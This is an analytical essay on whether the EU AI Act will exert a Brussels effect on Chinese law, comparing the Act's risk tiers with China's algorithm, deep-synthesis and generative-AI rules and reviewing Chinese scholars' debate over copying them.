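# The EU AI Act and the Brussels effect in Chinese legal scholarship

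## The Brussels effect, the EU AI Act and China's separate AI rules

The Brussels effect (布鲁塞尔效应) is the spread of European Union (EU) rules beyond the EU through the appeal of its market, without treaties or coercion. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, set out the idea in a 2012 article, *The Brussels Effect*, which she expanded into a 2020 book. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. Many scholars regard it as a model for privacy statutes elsewhere, including China's.

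In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law on artificial intelligence, which the EU adopted in 2024 as the AI Act. Since the proposal, Chinese legal scholars have argued about whether the Act will shape Chinese law, as the GDPR seemed to, and whether China should want it to. Meanwhile, China was writing its own AI rules, which took a quite different approach.

### Bradford's theory

Bradford starts from the "California effect", in which manufacturers who want to sell in California meet its strict standards and often apply them to everything they make, because one production process costs less than two. This was a known exception to what many writers on globalisation expected, which was that trade would weaken regulation as companies moved to wherever the rules were laxest. Bradford extends the California effect to the whole world and explains why Brussels sets global rules when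 Washington, Beijing and Tokyo also govern large markets. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the 2012 article, Bradford argues that market size is only one of five conditions, all of which must hold.

*Market size* matters because a foreign firm weighs the value of its European sales against the cost of complying. The result differs by industry. An EU directive on scrapped vehicles, which regulates recyclable parts and toxic metals, changed little for American car makers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but it affected Korean and Japanese makers, who had a strong presence there.

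*Regulatory capacity* means having expert institutions with the power to punish firms or shut them out of the market. In *Will the EU's AI Governance Scheme Produce a "Brussels Effect"?* (2024), Su Kezhen (苏可桢) and Shen Wei (沈伟) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University give the example of the EU's fines on Google in 2017, 2018 and 2019, which totaled nearly $10 billion.

The jurisdiction must also prefer *strict rules*, because only the strictest standard can override the others. A firm that meets it will usually satisfy the laxer ones too. The strictest corporate governance law was the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, so EU rules could not set the world's standard in that field.

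Bradford uses *inelastic targets* to mean things that cannot move away to escape a rule. Consumers are the standard example. A food company that dislikes an EU safety rule can comply or give up its European customers, but it cannot move those customers elsewhere. Capital can leave, so an EU tax on financial transactions might only send the trading to other financial centres.

With these four conditions in place, the EU can control what foreign firms do in its own market. For the rule to travel further, a firm has to apply it everywhere, and that depends on *non-divisibility*: the firm cannot cheaply, technically or lawfully make one version for the EU and another for everywhere else. In a 2021 interview about the book, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, said that this condition does most of the analytical work. It takes three forms:

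- Economic: separate versions would be possible but would cost too much. Dow Chemical announced that all of its production would comply with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the product.
- Technical: the firm cannot separate its European operations from the rest. Google could not easily isolate the data it collected in Europe, so it adjusted its data practices globally to EU privacy standards.
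- Legal: the transaction cannot lawfully go ahead in one place only. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the merger died worldwide, although American authorities had already cleared it.

The Brussels effect does not reach beyond the EU where companies can easily treat the European market separately. Film distributors use region codes on DVDs to sell different versions in different places. An employer can follow European labour law in Europe and offer shorter holidays elsewhere. What companies can separate also changes with technology. In the 2014 article, Bradford expected that technology companies might learn to separate what they could not separate then.

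Su and Shen depart from Bradford on non-divisibility. For Bradford, it is largely outside a government's control, because it follows from technology and from how firms organise their business. Su and Shen treat it, along with the choice of inelastic targets, as more a matter of regulatory technique that a legislator can build into a rule. If they are right, a state can set out to produce its own Brussels effect through careful drafting. On Bradford's account, drafting helps much less, because firms may still make two versions of a product even when a government picks its targets well.

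All of this describes the *de facto* Brussels effect, in which firms choose to follow EU rules worldwide and no other country changes its law. In the *de jure* effect, other states write similar rules into their own law. In the 2014 account, the *de facto* effect leads to the *de jure* effect because exporters that have already paid to meet the EU standard lobby for the same standard at home, so that domestic rivals bear the cost too. As an example of EU rules entering other countries' law, Su and Shen cite the EU's 2003 directive restricting hazardous substances in electronics, after which China, Japan, South Korea and California passed similar legislation.

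By 2021 Bradford was describing the de jure effect more broadly. Governments might also copy EU law because it offers a detailed, ready-made template, because the EU gives technical help, or because their own citizens respect the European example. Marco Almada, a law professor in Madrid, observes in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025) that people now use "Brussels effect" as shorthand for any influence the EU has on lawmaking abroad. An article in a Chinese law that resembles an EU one is weak evidence for the effect in the strict sense, which requires the European market to influence companies and those companies to influence the Chinese legislator. In the loose sense, it would be enough for one drafter to have read the EU text with interest.

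Bradford said in the same interview that the five conditions would give China "a clear roadmap" to becoming a source of such rules, provided that it truly opened its market to foreign companies. But Bradford expected this to take a long time, arguing that regulatory capacity and public demand for protective rules depend more on income per head than on the total size of the economy. Bradford thought China had so far exported its standards mainly by building infrastructure abroad.

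### The AI Act as adopted in 2024

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The following describes the original text, before Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended it in July 2026. It has 113 articles and thirteen annexes, and Almada describes it as both a technical regulation and a rights-based instrument. The Act takes its approach from EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer has to show that a product meets the requirements before selling it. It applies that approach to harms that product law did not traditionally cover, such as discrimination.

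Lawyers usually summarise the Act as four risk tiers, although its articles do not use "limited risk" or "minimal risk" as categories.

Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices, including social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour or character and then treats them badly in unrelated settings or more harshly than their behaviour justifies.

*High-risk* systems are lawful, but most of the Act's duties apply to them. A system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside safety assessment under EU law, such as certain medical devices, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software that screens job applications is on the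 list. A provider can take a listed system out of the tier by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people.

*Limited-risk* uses carry disclosure duties under Article 50. The provider of a chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must generally disclose that it is artificial. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is *minimal-risk*, and the Act places almost no duties on it.

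For high-risk systems, the provider (the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name) must do the following under Articles 9 to 15:

- run a risk-management process through the system's whole life;
- use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and examined for bias;
- write technical documentation, and build in automatic logging of events;
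- give the organisations that will use the system clear instructions;
- design the system so that a person can oversee it, override it and stop it;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider must then carry out a conformity assessment before sale. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this itself, without an outside inspector. It must also affix the CE mark, enter most Annex III systems in a register, and report serious incidents after sale. Organisations that use such a system, which the Act calls deployers, have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs.

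This scheme grades uses, but a large language model has no single use, so the Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, meaning models usable for many tasks. Their providers must write technical documentation for regulators and give information to the companies that build on the model, in line with two annexes listed in a summary by the EU's workplace-safety agency (EU-OSHA, 2024). They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties, including reporting serious incidents and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold based on the scale of the technology, not its use.

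Article 2 of the Act binds any provider that places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, as well as providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output inside it. The Act therefore covers a Chinese company that screens applicants for a German employer from a server in Hangzhou. Chinese authors often call such extraterritorial reach long-arm jurisdiction (长臂管辖), and some, including Su and Shen, treat it as part of how the Brussels effect works. Under Bradford's definition, the two are different. The Hangzhou company obeys the Act for its German client because the law binds it. The Brussels effect begins if the company then gives its Chinese clients the same product.

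Chapter XII of the Act sets the maximum fines. A prohibited practice carries a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most other breaches carry up to €15 million or 3%, and giving authorities false or misleading information carries up to €7.5 million or 1%, according to a chart in Steptoe's *What Are the Risks in Case of Non-Compliance* (2024). For smaller companies, the lower of the two figures applies. The Commission itself imposes the fines for general-purpose models, which are up to €15 million or 3% under Article 101.

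### China's three departmental rules

China had no general AI statute when the EU adopted its Act. Its central texts on AI were three departmental rules (部门规章), which ministries and agencies issue on their own authority and which rank below national statutes. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, led on all three. The rules are subordinate to general statutes on cybersecurity and data security, and to the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) of 2021.

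The earliest of the three is the *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services* (互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定, 2021), which four agencies issued jointly and which took effect on 1 March 2022. It covers internet services in mainland China that use any of five kinds of algorithm: those that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results, or dispatch work and make scheduling decisions. It binds the companies that provide these services, including short-video feeds, shopping sites and food-delivery platforms. They must publicise the basic principles, purposes and operating mechanisms of their algorithms, according to Digital Watch's *China publishes new rules on algorithm recommendations*. They must also let users switch off personalised recommendations, and label any unlabelled algorithmically generated content they find before passing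 it on. They may not use a customer's habits to charge that customer an unreasonably different price.

Services with "public-opinion attributes or social-mobilisation capacity" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力) face heavier duties. Earlier Chinese rules give forums, chat groups, short video and livestreaming as examples. Within ten working days of launch, their providers must file the algorithm with the regulator, along with its type, its field of use and a self-assessment report. They must also undergo a security assessment. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, China's later AI rules refer back to this filing duty. Chinese regulators supervise these services more closely because the services can sway or gather large numbers of people, whereas the AI Act is concerned with health, safety and individual rights.

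The fines are much smaller than Europe's, but providers can face larger penalties under other Chinese laws. For most breaches, the penalty article sets a range of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000) when a provider fails to correct the problem or the case is serious, according to Digital Policy Alert's English text. Under the same article, if a higher law already punishes the conduct, that law applies instead. Where personal data is involved, that can mean the PIPL, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. Regulators can also suspend a service's updates, which may hurt a platform more than the fine.

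The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis in Internet Information Services* (互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定) took effect on 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis (深度合成) is the Chinese legal term for generating or altering text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes by algorithm, as face-swapping and voice-cloning apps do. The provisions cover more parties than the earlier rule, binding service providers, the "technical supporters" who supply the underlying technology, and users. Providers must put a technical mark in everything their service generates or edits, without interfering with its use. If the content could confuse or mislead the public, as a synthetic voice or a swapped face could, they must also add a conspicuous label. Providers must check users' real identities, and those offering face or voice editing must prompt users to obtain separate consent from the person whose face or voice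 is edited. As under the algorithm rule, services with public-opinion attributes or social-mobilisation capacity have a filing duty, which now extends to technical supporters. Tools that edit faces, voices or other biometric information need a security assessment, as do new products and functions able to sway opinion or mobilise people.

Seven agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services* (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法), which took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies or laboratories that develop or use a model without offering it to that public. The Measures bind providers, including those who offer a model to other businesses through a programming interface. Providers must train on data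 from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it. They are also legally responsible as producers of online content, so a model's output is in effect treated as the company's own publication. The Measures refer to the deep synthesis rule for labelling requirements. Services with public-opinion attributes or social-mobilisation capacity need a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the earlier rules. The Measures reach abroad only in that the Cyberspace Administration can have a foreign service blocked if it is offered into China and breaks the rules.

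### Grading uses or regulating services

The EU grades uses of AI across the whole economy in one statute, while China regulates technologies and services one at a time through departmental rules. Chinese scholars start from this contrast. Su and Shen describe the Chinese approach as mainly scenario-based regulation (场景化规制), which sets duties according to the setting in which someone uses AI. They consider this approach varied and flexible but say it lacks a unified top-level design. They think the EU's single statute applies more widely and lowers compliance costs, but that its general rules may fit particular industries badly.

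The label "scenario-based" does not quite fit the three rules, whose titles refer to kinds of technology. Chinese law also uses grading. The algorithm rule provides for graded and classified management of providers, by criteria such as the number of users and the importance of the data, and the generative AI measures call for graded supervision. But neither contains a list like Annex III that a company could use to find out in advance which grade its product falls into.

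The two designs can treat the same product very differently. Software that a company runs in-house to screen job applicants is high-risk in the EU and subject to the full set of duties. In China it falls outside all three rules because it is not a service to the public, and the main constraint is a PIPL article that requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. China is stricter on a popular face-swapping app. The AI Act mostly requires marking the app's output and disclosing deepfakes, while in China the provider has to verify its users, label the output, prompt users to obtain consent from the people whose faces they use, pass a security assessment and, if the app can sway public opinion, file its algorithm.

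## From the GDPR to the AI Act, 2018 to 2024: would EU rules spread to China again?

Many who expected China to follow the AI Act were thinking of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which China adopted in August 2021. Several of its articles closely track the GDPR, but the similarity varies considerably between articles and has more than one possible cause.

### What China took from the GDPR

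The GDPR and the PIPL are most alike in their extraterritorial reach. Article 3 of the GDPR covers organisations established in the EU, as well as organisations abroad that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. *Extraterritorial Application of Chinese Personal Information Protection Law* (2021), on the legal blog Conflict of Laws, compares this with Article 3 of the PIPL, which covers the handling of personal information inside China. The PIPL also covers companies abroad that handle data about people in China to sell to them or analyse their behaviour. It also applies in any other circumstances that laws or administrative regulations specify, so China can extend the law's reach without amending it.

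China's rules on automated decisions borrow an idea from the GDPR and add Chinese concerns. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Under Article 24 of the PIPL, a person can refuse such a decision and demand an explanation. The same article requires companies to let people opt out of personalised marketing and bans unreasonable differences in price. The price rule responds to Chinese anger at platforms that charged loyal customers more (大数据杀熟).

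The GDPR and the PIPL differ most on state power. Both cover public bodies, although the EU deals with policing in a separate directive. Articles 33 to 37 of the PIPL require state organs to stay within their legal powers and to notify people whose data they handle, unless the law requires secrecy or the notice would interfere with their duties. Independent authorities enforce the GDPR, while in China the Cyberspace Administration and other government departments supervise the rest of the government. The PIPL also lets the state blacklist overseas organisations and retaliate against countries that discriminate against Chinese companies, two powers that DigiChina's *Personal Data, Global Effects* had highlighted in the draft. Legal experts interviewed for the South China Morning Post's *China's privacy law borrows a page from Europe's GDPR* said the PIPL went further than the GDPR in keeping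 data inside the country.

So China copied the parts of the GDPR that extend a state's reach much more closely than the parts that restrain the state. Wenlong Li and Jiahong Chen (2024) base a theory on this kind of selective borrowing in *From Brussels effect to gravity assists*. The title refers to the way a spacecraft swings past a planet to gain speed for a journey elsewhere. In their account, China had previously failed to pass a privacy statute, then used the GDPR as a template for a law that served its own aims, including control over the internet within its borders. They expect the two laws to share principles but increasingly differ in practice.

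This fits the PIPL well, but it would be hard to disprove, because almost any mixture of copying and departure would fit it too. Li and Chen's survey of older theories is more useful for testing influence. In 1992 the political scientist Colin Bennett listed five reasons why privacy laws in different countries converge: common technical problems, copying, networks of experts, harmonisation through international bodies, and pressure from another state. The privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf later added a sixth, the economic power of multinational companies, which is the only one that resembles Bradford's mechanism.

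For the PIPL there is good evidence of both copying and domestic demand. China's non-binding standard on personal information, the main reference for regulators before the PIPL, dates from May 2018. The GDPR began to apply that month, but its text had been public for two years. *Assessing the Chinese Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) and Beyond* (Wang, Chang and Chen, 2025) traces the law to growing controversies over data within China and the need for stronger enforcement. Neither copying nor domestic demand requires Chinese exporters to have lobbied for European rules, so the precedent supports the loose sense of the Brussels effect much better than the strict one.

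### Splitting off the European business

Bradford's theory begins with companies, though, and the GDPR might have changed their behavior regardless of what the Chinese legislature thought. Zhao Haile (赵海乐, 2023), a law scholar at Jilin University, doubts that it changed much. *The Limits of the "Brussels Effect" of EU Digital Market Rules and China's Response* starts with the example of an American farm that wants to sell non-GM maize to Europe. Because maize cross-pollinates, the farm has to give up GM maize altogether. Digital products, by contrast, are easy to copy and alter, and Zhao argues that their makers can follow European rules in Europe without following them elsewhere.

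PayPal serves the EU through a company in Luxembourg and much of the rest of the world through one in Singapore. Customers choose their location from a menu, and their contract and the law governing it depend on that choice. After an EU competition case about Google favouring its own services, the company set up a separate European shopping unit and left its American business as it was. When Spain made Google pay for news links, the company closed Google News there but kept it running elsewhere. Alibaba's international site has a section for the EU in its privacy policy, and Amazon shows different privacy notices in different countries.

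Zhao explains this by the costs and benefits to a company of applying EU rules worldwide. The company pays for compliance everywhere and may lose revenue from targeted advertising. It gains little, because it can sell in Europe without doing so, and showing different terms to different users costs almost nothing. Its reputation doesn't improve much either, since there is no agreed global standard for data as there is for labour. The "right to be forgotten" lets people have links about themselves removed from search results, but the EU's own Court of Justice held in 2019 that Google did not have to apply it worldwide.

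Zhao chose real examples to illustrate the argument, but some support it less than others. PayPal obtained its Luxembourg banking licence in 2007, long before the GDPR, so it did not split the business to escape that law. Separate privacy notices also do not show whether the systems behind them differ. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a long forecast of how the AI Act would spread, offers evidence on the other side. It cites a 2019 Princeton thesis in which 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to delete their data and the right to take it elsewhere, as the GDPR requires for Europeans. So although companies can evidently treat European users separately, many gave Americans the same two rights.

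Zhao applies the same reasoning to governments, which copy EU law when they expect to gain by it. China had gained little by copying. By late 2023 the European Commission had not issued an "adequacy decision" for China, which would let personal data flow freely there from the EU, although Zhao considers the PIPL extremely similar to the EU model. Japan had one even though it did not recognise the right to be forgotten. China adopted only part of the GDPR's right to move data between services and left the conditions to its regulator. Zhao thinks a stronger version would burden Chinese platforms trying to compete abroad.

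Trade deals with the United States are another obstacle in Zhao's account, because they commit governments to lighter digital rules. According to a Chinese briefing, *CSIS Scholars Discuss a New US Strategy for Influencing Digital Regulation* (2026), the Trump administration wrote such terms into its 2025 agreements with small and medium-sized partners to stop EU rules from spreading. The terms may matter a good deal for those partners, but they are little evidence of whether EU rules will spread to China.

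### Testing the AI Act against the five conditions

A few months after Zhao's article, Su and Shen took up the same question for AI in the same journal, *Deutschland-Studien* (德国研究). They go through Bradford's five conditions in turn and find four more or less satisfied.

They say that the EU's consumers attract businesses more than any other market's do, as the EU's record in consumer protection, the environment and data shows, but they do not estimate the size of the European market for AI. Any effect on China depends on how much Chinese AI companies sell in Europe, and Siegmann and Anderljung observed in 2022 that the dominant Chinese technology companies mostly did not operate outside China.

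Su and Shen also argue that the EU has the capacity to regulate. They cite the fines on Google and point out that the Act stops member states from passing conflicting rules, which keeps the single market whole and gives the EU its leverage. This argument is sound but limited, because their evidence of enforcement comes from competition law, where the Commission had decades of experience.

They call the Act the strictest set of AI rules in existence, which would satisfy the condition of strict rules. But it isn't stricter than China's rules on every point. A chatbot could meet every requirement of the AI Act and still break Chinese rules on content, labelling and algorithm filing, so a company selling in both places would need a Chinese version anyway. Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that other states may protect fundamental rights more strictly than the Act does,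 because it handles those rights through product-safety law, which suits measurable risks. They still expect the Act to spread, and worry that its weak protection of rights will spread with it.

Su and Shen also find that the Act regulates inelastic targets. It protects consumers in the EU and puts duties on companies all along the supply chain, which leaves a provider less room to escape the rules by rearranging its business.

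The last condition is non-divisibility, and they think the Brussels effect may fail there. They accept that training a model is so expensive that developers may prefer to build one that meets the Act and sell it everywhere. But they also cite Zhao's list of ways to split a digital business, and add that the EU lags behind in AI and so may not understand the technology well enough to write rules that companies cannot confine to their EU products. For example, they say the EU added general-purpose AI to the legislation only after ChatGPT became famous. If developers learn to make a cheap "EU special edition" (欧盟特供), the Brussels effect might not extend to AI.

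Both sides of this argument need more detail than Su and Shen give. The cost of training matters only if a rule forces a company to train differently. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", where a company has to change something fundamental early in development and then maintain two versions. A notice telling users that they are talking to a machine doesn't require early forking, and a company can switch it on for Europe alone. Risk management and the accuracy of high-risk systems are harder to confine to one market. A single verdict on non-divisibility for the whole Act will therefore be wrong about some duties, so each duty has to be judged separately.

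Su and Shen conclude that the outcome will largely depend on how far the EU develops its own AI. This does not follow from Bradford's theory, which requires a large market of buyers. For example, the EU fined Google when it had no rival search engine of its own.

They also ask whether the Act matches what governments already agree on. They compare it with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, which China, the United States and the EU all signed that year, and find that the Act covers safety, ethics, transparency and innovation but lacks provisions on international cooperation. They worry that its demands are so heavy that other countries will ignore them and companies will divide their markets.

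To support this, they cite a 2018 working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman on technology venture investment after the GDPR. In Su and Shen's summary, smaller EU companies had trouble raising money in the six months after the law took effect, while large companies gained an advantage in compliance. This is evidence that strict rules can hurt companies at home, but it is poor evidence about whether the rules spread, because the paper studied investment over a few months and countries went on copying the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung counted six countries with similar rules by 2022, including Japan and Argentina.

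Su and Shen worked largely from drafts. Their footnotes cite the Commission's 2021 proposal and compromise texts from 2022, and they quote a definition of AI as software built with listed techniques. The adopted Act dropped that list and defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output. Their complaint that the definition is too broad addresses the older wording, though it may still partly apply. A more serious problem for their test is that they do not examine the final duties for general-purpose models, some of which concern training, where splitting a product is hardest.

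### Shen Weixing's alternative: shared needs

On 26 April 2024, six weeks after the European Parliament approved the Act, Hong Kong University held an online discussion that drew almost 6,000 viewers. The organisers' summary is the Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law's *Will the EU's AI Act Have a 'Brussels Effect' on China?* (2024). The European speakers were Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations on the Act, and Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina. The Chinese speakers were Shen Weixing (申卫星) of Tsinghua University and Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) of the China University of Political Science and Law, who spoke mainly about the difficulty of grading risks in advance.

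Shen Weixing argued that a law spreads to other countries when it meets needs they share. Governments learn from each other and adapt what they learn to their own circumstances, so passing a law first or having geopolitical weight is not enough to make it spread. If other countries did take up the AI Act, Shen said, it would be because the Act had captured "the most resonant consensus", not because of a Brussels effect.

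This explanation conflicts with only half of Bradford's theory, the part about why legislatures copy EU rules. In the same answer, Shen Weixing accepted that the size of the European market had led many American and Chinese companies to comply with the GDPR, which is how the *de facto* effect starts.

Shen Weixing's argument contradicts only one version of the *de jure* effect, the one that works through exporters' lobbying. It is close to Bradford's broader account, which already includes governments that find the EU text useful, and to Siegmann and Anderljung's "blueprint" route, in which states adopt EU rules because they expect them to serve their own goals. The evidence on lobbying supports Shen Weixing. Siegmann and Anderljung found that route demonstrated for only one EU regulation, a voluntary scheme for environmental management. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, likewise treats the copying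 of the GDPR by foreign legislatures as separate from the market effect on companies.

However, the shared need for a privacy law cannot fully explain why so many countries, including China, chose articles that look like the GDPR's, since they could have met that need in several ways. It probably also mattered that the EU had a detailed text ready.

### Who may regulate whom

Shen Weixing also said that the AI Act, like the GDPR, reached beyond Europe. Hacker replied that it applies only to those who use their models or offer AI services in the EU. Hacker considered this ordinary, since European companies in China have to follow Chinese rules. Artigas added that European and foreign companies face the same duties when they serve the European market, and that the Act does not stop a European company from selling a banned system, such as social scoring, outside the EU.

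Eight months later, Xu Wei (徐伟) and Zhang Limei (张丽梅), two scholars in Chongqing, put the Chinese objection much more strongly in *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024). They argue that the EU decided to write the rules for AI after falling behind in it, and that the Act's high standards and penalties are meant to keep foreign companies out and protect European ones. They also say that applying the Act so far beyond the EU ignores differences between countries, invites conflicts of law and weakens multilateral cooperation.

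The charge of protectionism is the weaker part of Xu and Zhang's argument. They infer it from the EU's position in the industry and do not identify a duty that applies only to foreign companies. If strict rules protected European industry, one would expect young European companies to benefit, but the investment study that Su and Shen cite suggests the opposite.

The complaint about multilateralism is stronger, because Hacker slightly understated the Act's reach by leaving out its rule on output used in the EU. Hacker also acknowledged that the Act is unusual on copyright, which normally stops at the border. European authors can object to the use of their work for training AI, and on Hacker's reading, a developer that offers a model in Europe must respect those objections even if it trained the model in Beijing. Artigas was more cautious, saying that the Act does not directly address copyright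 in generative AI.

If Hacker is right, this duty would be one of the hardest for a company to confine to Europe. It cannot easily remove an author's work from a finished model for European users alone, so it would have to leave the work out for everyone or train a second model. The Act may then be less divisible than Su and Shen thought.

Xu and Zhang's own proposals weaken their objection. They criticise China's three departmental rules for applying only within China, and want a Chinese AI law to cover activities abroad that affect, or might affect, China's national interests, public interests or individuals' rights. That is broader than the AI Act, because it could cover a company that sells nothing in China. They also propose a mechanism to block other countries' long-arm jurisdiction. China already claims European-style extraterritorial reach in the PIPL, so Hacker's comparison is fair.

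### An early forecast for China

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast in August 2022, based on the Commission's first proposal. They thought the Act was more likely to influence legislation in China than in the United States, because China had already borrowed from EU rules on privacy, chemicals, hazardous substances in electronics and the labelling of GM food. They counted any spread of EU rules as a Brussels effect, whatever caused it. They thought a direct effect on companies in China was less likely, because the few Chinese technology companies with large businesses abroad already ran separate products for foreign markets, as ByteDance does with TikTok.

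They had two reservations. China had started to write its own rules for recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content, which left less room for a European model, and it was unlikely to copy protections against the state's own use of AI. But they exaggerated in writing that the PIPL gives no protection at all against state uses of personal data, since its articles on state organs give some.

By the end of 2024, the reservations had proved more accurate than the main forecast. Within a year of the report, China had issued rules on deep synthesis and generative AI, and neither set followed the Act's risk tiers. A general AI law, where a European model would have been most useful, made little progress. Xu and Zhang record that the State Council, China's cabinet, planned in both 2023 and 2024 to submit a draft to the legislature, but that the legislature's own five-year plan of September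 2023 did not mention one. The forecast about companies could not yet be tested, because none of the Act's duties applied until February 2025.

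## The dispute over copying the risk tiers, 2024 to 2025

The State Council had put a general AI law on its legislative plan but there was no official draft, so Chinese scholars argued over what such a law should contain. They often confused the question of whether China should grade AI by risk, as the EU does, with whether it should pass a single statute. These questions are separate, because a single statute can omit risk tiers, and separate rules can each have their own grades, as China's roughly do already.

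### Grading AI by risk

Zhang Linghan raised several objections to the tiers at the Hong Kong discussion in April 2024, according to the summary by the Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law. Zhang accepted that grading lets regulators step in before harm occurs and lowers the cost of supervision and compliance. But the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Zhang argued that AI's short history has left little good data for estimating either. Zhang also objected that assessments depend increasingly on ethics, policy and culture, which differ between countries.

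Zhang's main objection was that the EU's list reflects how important a field is more than how risky the AI is. AI in courts looks high-risk because courts matter a great deal, but some of the software in China's "smart courts" only helps judges manage their cases and could do little harm. Zhang also argued that early restriction can defeat its own purpose. Self-driving cars and tools that assess job applicants may become safer as more people use them and developers gather more data, and restricting them from the start may prevent that improvement.

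Carme Artigas replied that the Act defines its high-risk categories well and allows for updates. The articles contain the general rules, and an annex, which is easier to change, lists the high-risk uses. Philipp Hacker had already illustrated the Act's exemption for minor tasks with hiring software, which is high-risk if it assesses candidates but not if it only schedules interviews.

This mostly answers the smart-court example, and the Act's recitals also exclude purely administrative software in courts. It only partly answers the argument about learning through use. The Commission can take a use off the list once it no longer poses a significant risk, but if Zhang is right, the restriction keeps developers from gathering the evidence needed to show that. How much this matters depends on how heavy the duties are in practice. A high-risk label does not ban a product, and most providers of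 listed systems check their own compliance. The duties did not yet apply in 2024, so nobody could point to a tool they had kept off the market.

Self-driving cars are a poor example for this argument because the Act's high-risk requirements do not bind car makers directly. The Act leaves road vehicles to EU vehicle-safety law, whose drafters must take those requirements into account.

Xu and Zhang use the same two examples as Zhang Linghan and propose grading risk more flexibly. They would assign each setting its own risk level, based on how many people the system reaches, how mature the technology is, how likely accidents are, how far the effects spread, and which interests the system could harm and how badly. A self-driving system might start as high-risk and move to low-risk as the technology and the roads improve.

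Xu and Zhang also worry that the Act's ban on manipulation, read strictly, could cover the personalised recommendations on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and on the shopping site Taobao, because these recommendations influence people without their noticing. They would allow such recommendations but prohibit "dark patterns", such as registering customers or renewing their subscriptions without consent.

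The adopted text makes their strict reading unlikely. Article 5 bans a technique only if it materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An ordinary shopping recommendation would rarely meet those conditions. Xu and Zhang's own test resembles Article 7 of the Act, which sets out what the Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the high-risk list, including how widely people use the system and how severe the harm could be.

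They are more persuasive about the grading in China's existing rules. Without detailed standards, regulators struggle to sort algorithms consistently, and the grades risk becoming a formality. But this is a reason to make the grading more detailed, as the EU has done.

### Ding Xiaodong's alternative

Ding Xiaodong (丁晓东), a law professor at Renmin University, published a full Chinese translation of the Act in 2024. In *The Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Risk*, Ding (2024) traces the Act's problems to its attempt to regulate all AI risk uniformly. The Act covers both product risks and risks to fundamental rights, which creates tension within it. Ding also calls its risk tiers unscientific and rigid, and considers its treatment of large models unreasonable.

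Ding wants China to adopt scenario-based regulation, with rules that depend on the industry and the existing legal relationships in which people use AI. The law would mainly regulate whoever uses AI, or the finished product that contains it. The state would regulate the underlying systems and their providers mainly to protect national security and prevent major threats to public safety, and leave the rest to self-regulation. Ding would also treat companies and public authorities differently, relying on tort law for companies, under which victims sue after the harm occurs.

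Much therefore depends on whether tort law can replace duties imposed before sale. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software gave them a low score, let alone prove why, and may not have lost enough to justify a lawsuit. Ding (2025), in *From the Internet and Personal Information to Artificial Intelligence*, notes that digital technology can do a small harm to a very large number of people, while traditional tort law developed around deliberate acts that affected few. Ding wants tort law to focus less on fault and causation and more on who should bear responsibility, and to aim at deterring harm and protecting groups. Unless courts take this approach, relying on lawsuits after sale instead of duties before it would leave many applicants without a practical remedy.

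Other critics of the tiers had the opposite worry. *On the Basic Path of Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024) objected that managing risk is difficult and lets harm happen. Some scholars, however, favoured borrowing from the EU, including Wang Chunxiao (王春晓) and Li Huaisheng (李怀胜), who recommended a risk-based framework adapted to Chinese conditions in *Risk-Oriented Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024).

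### One statute or separate rules

On the second question, Xu and Zhang report that Ding would first write rules for particular fields and settings and consider a unified law later. Zhou Hanhua (周汉华, 2024), in *On the Positioning of China's AI Legislation*, likewise recommends "small, quick steps", because the damage from a one-size-fits-all law could be hard to undo. But Zhou also criticizes some of the existing rules for treating AI as a matter of information content, an approach Zhou considers a poor fit for a productive technology.

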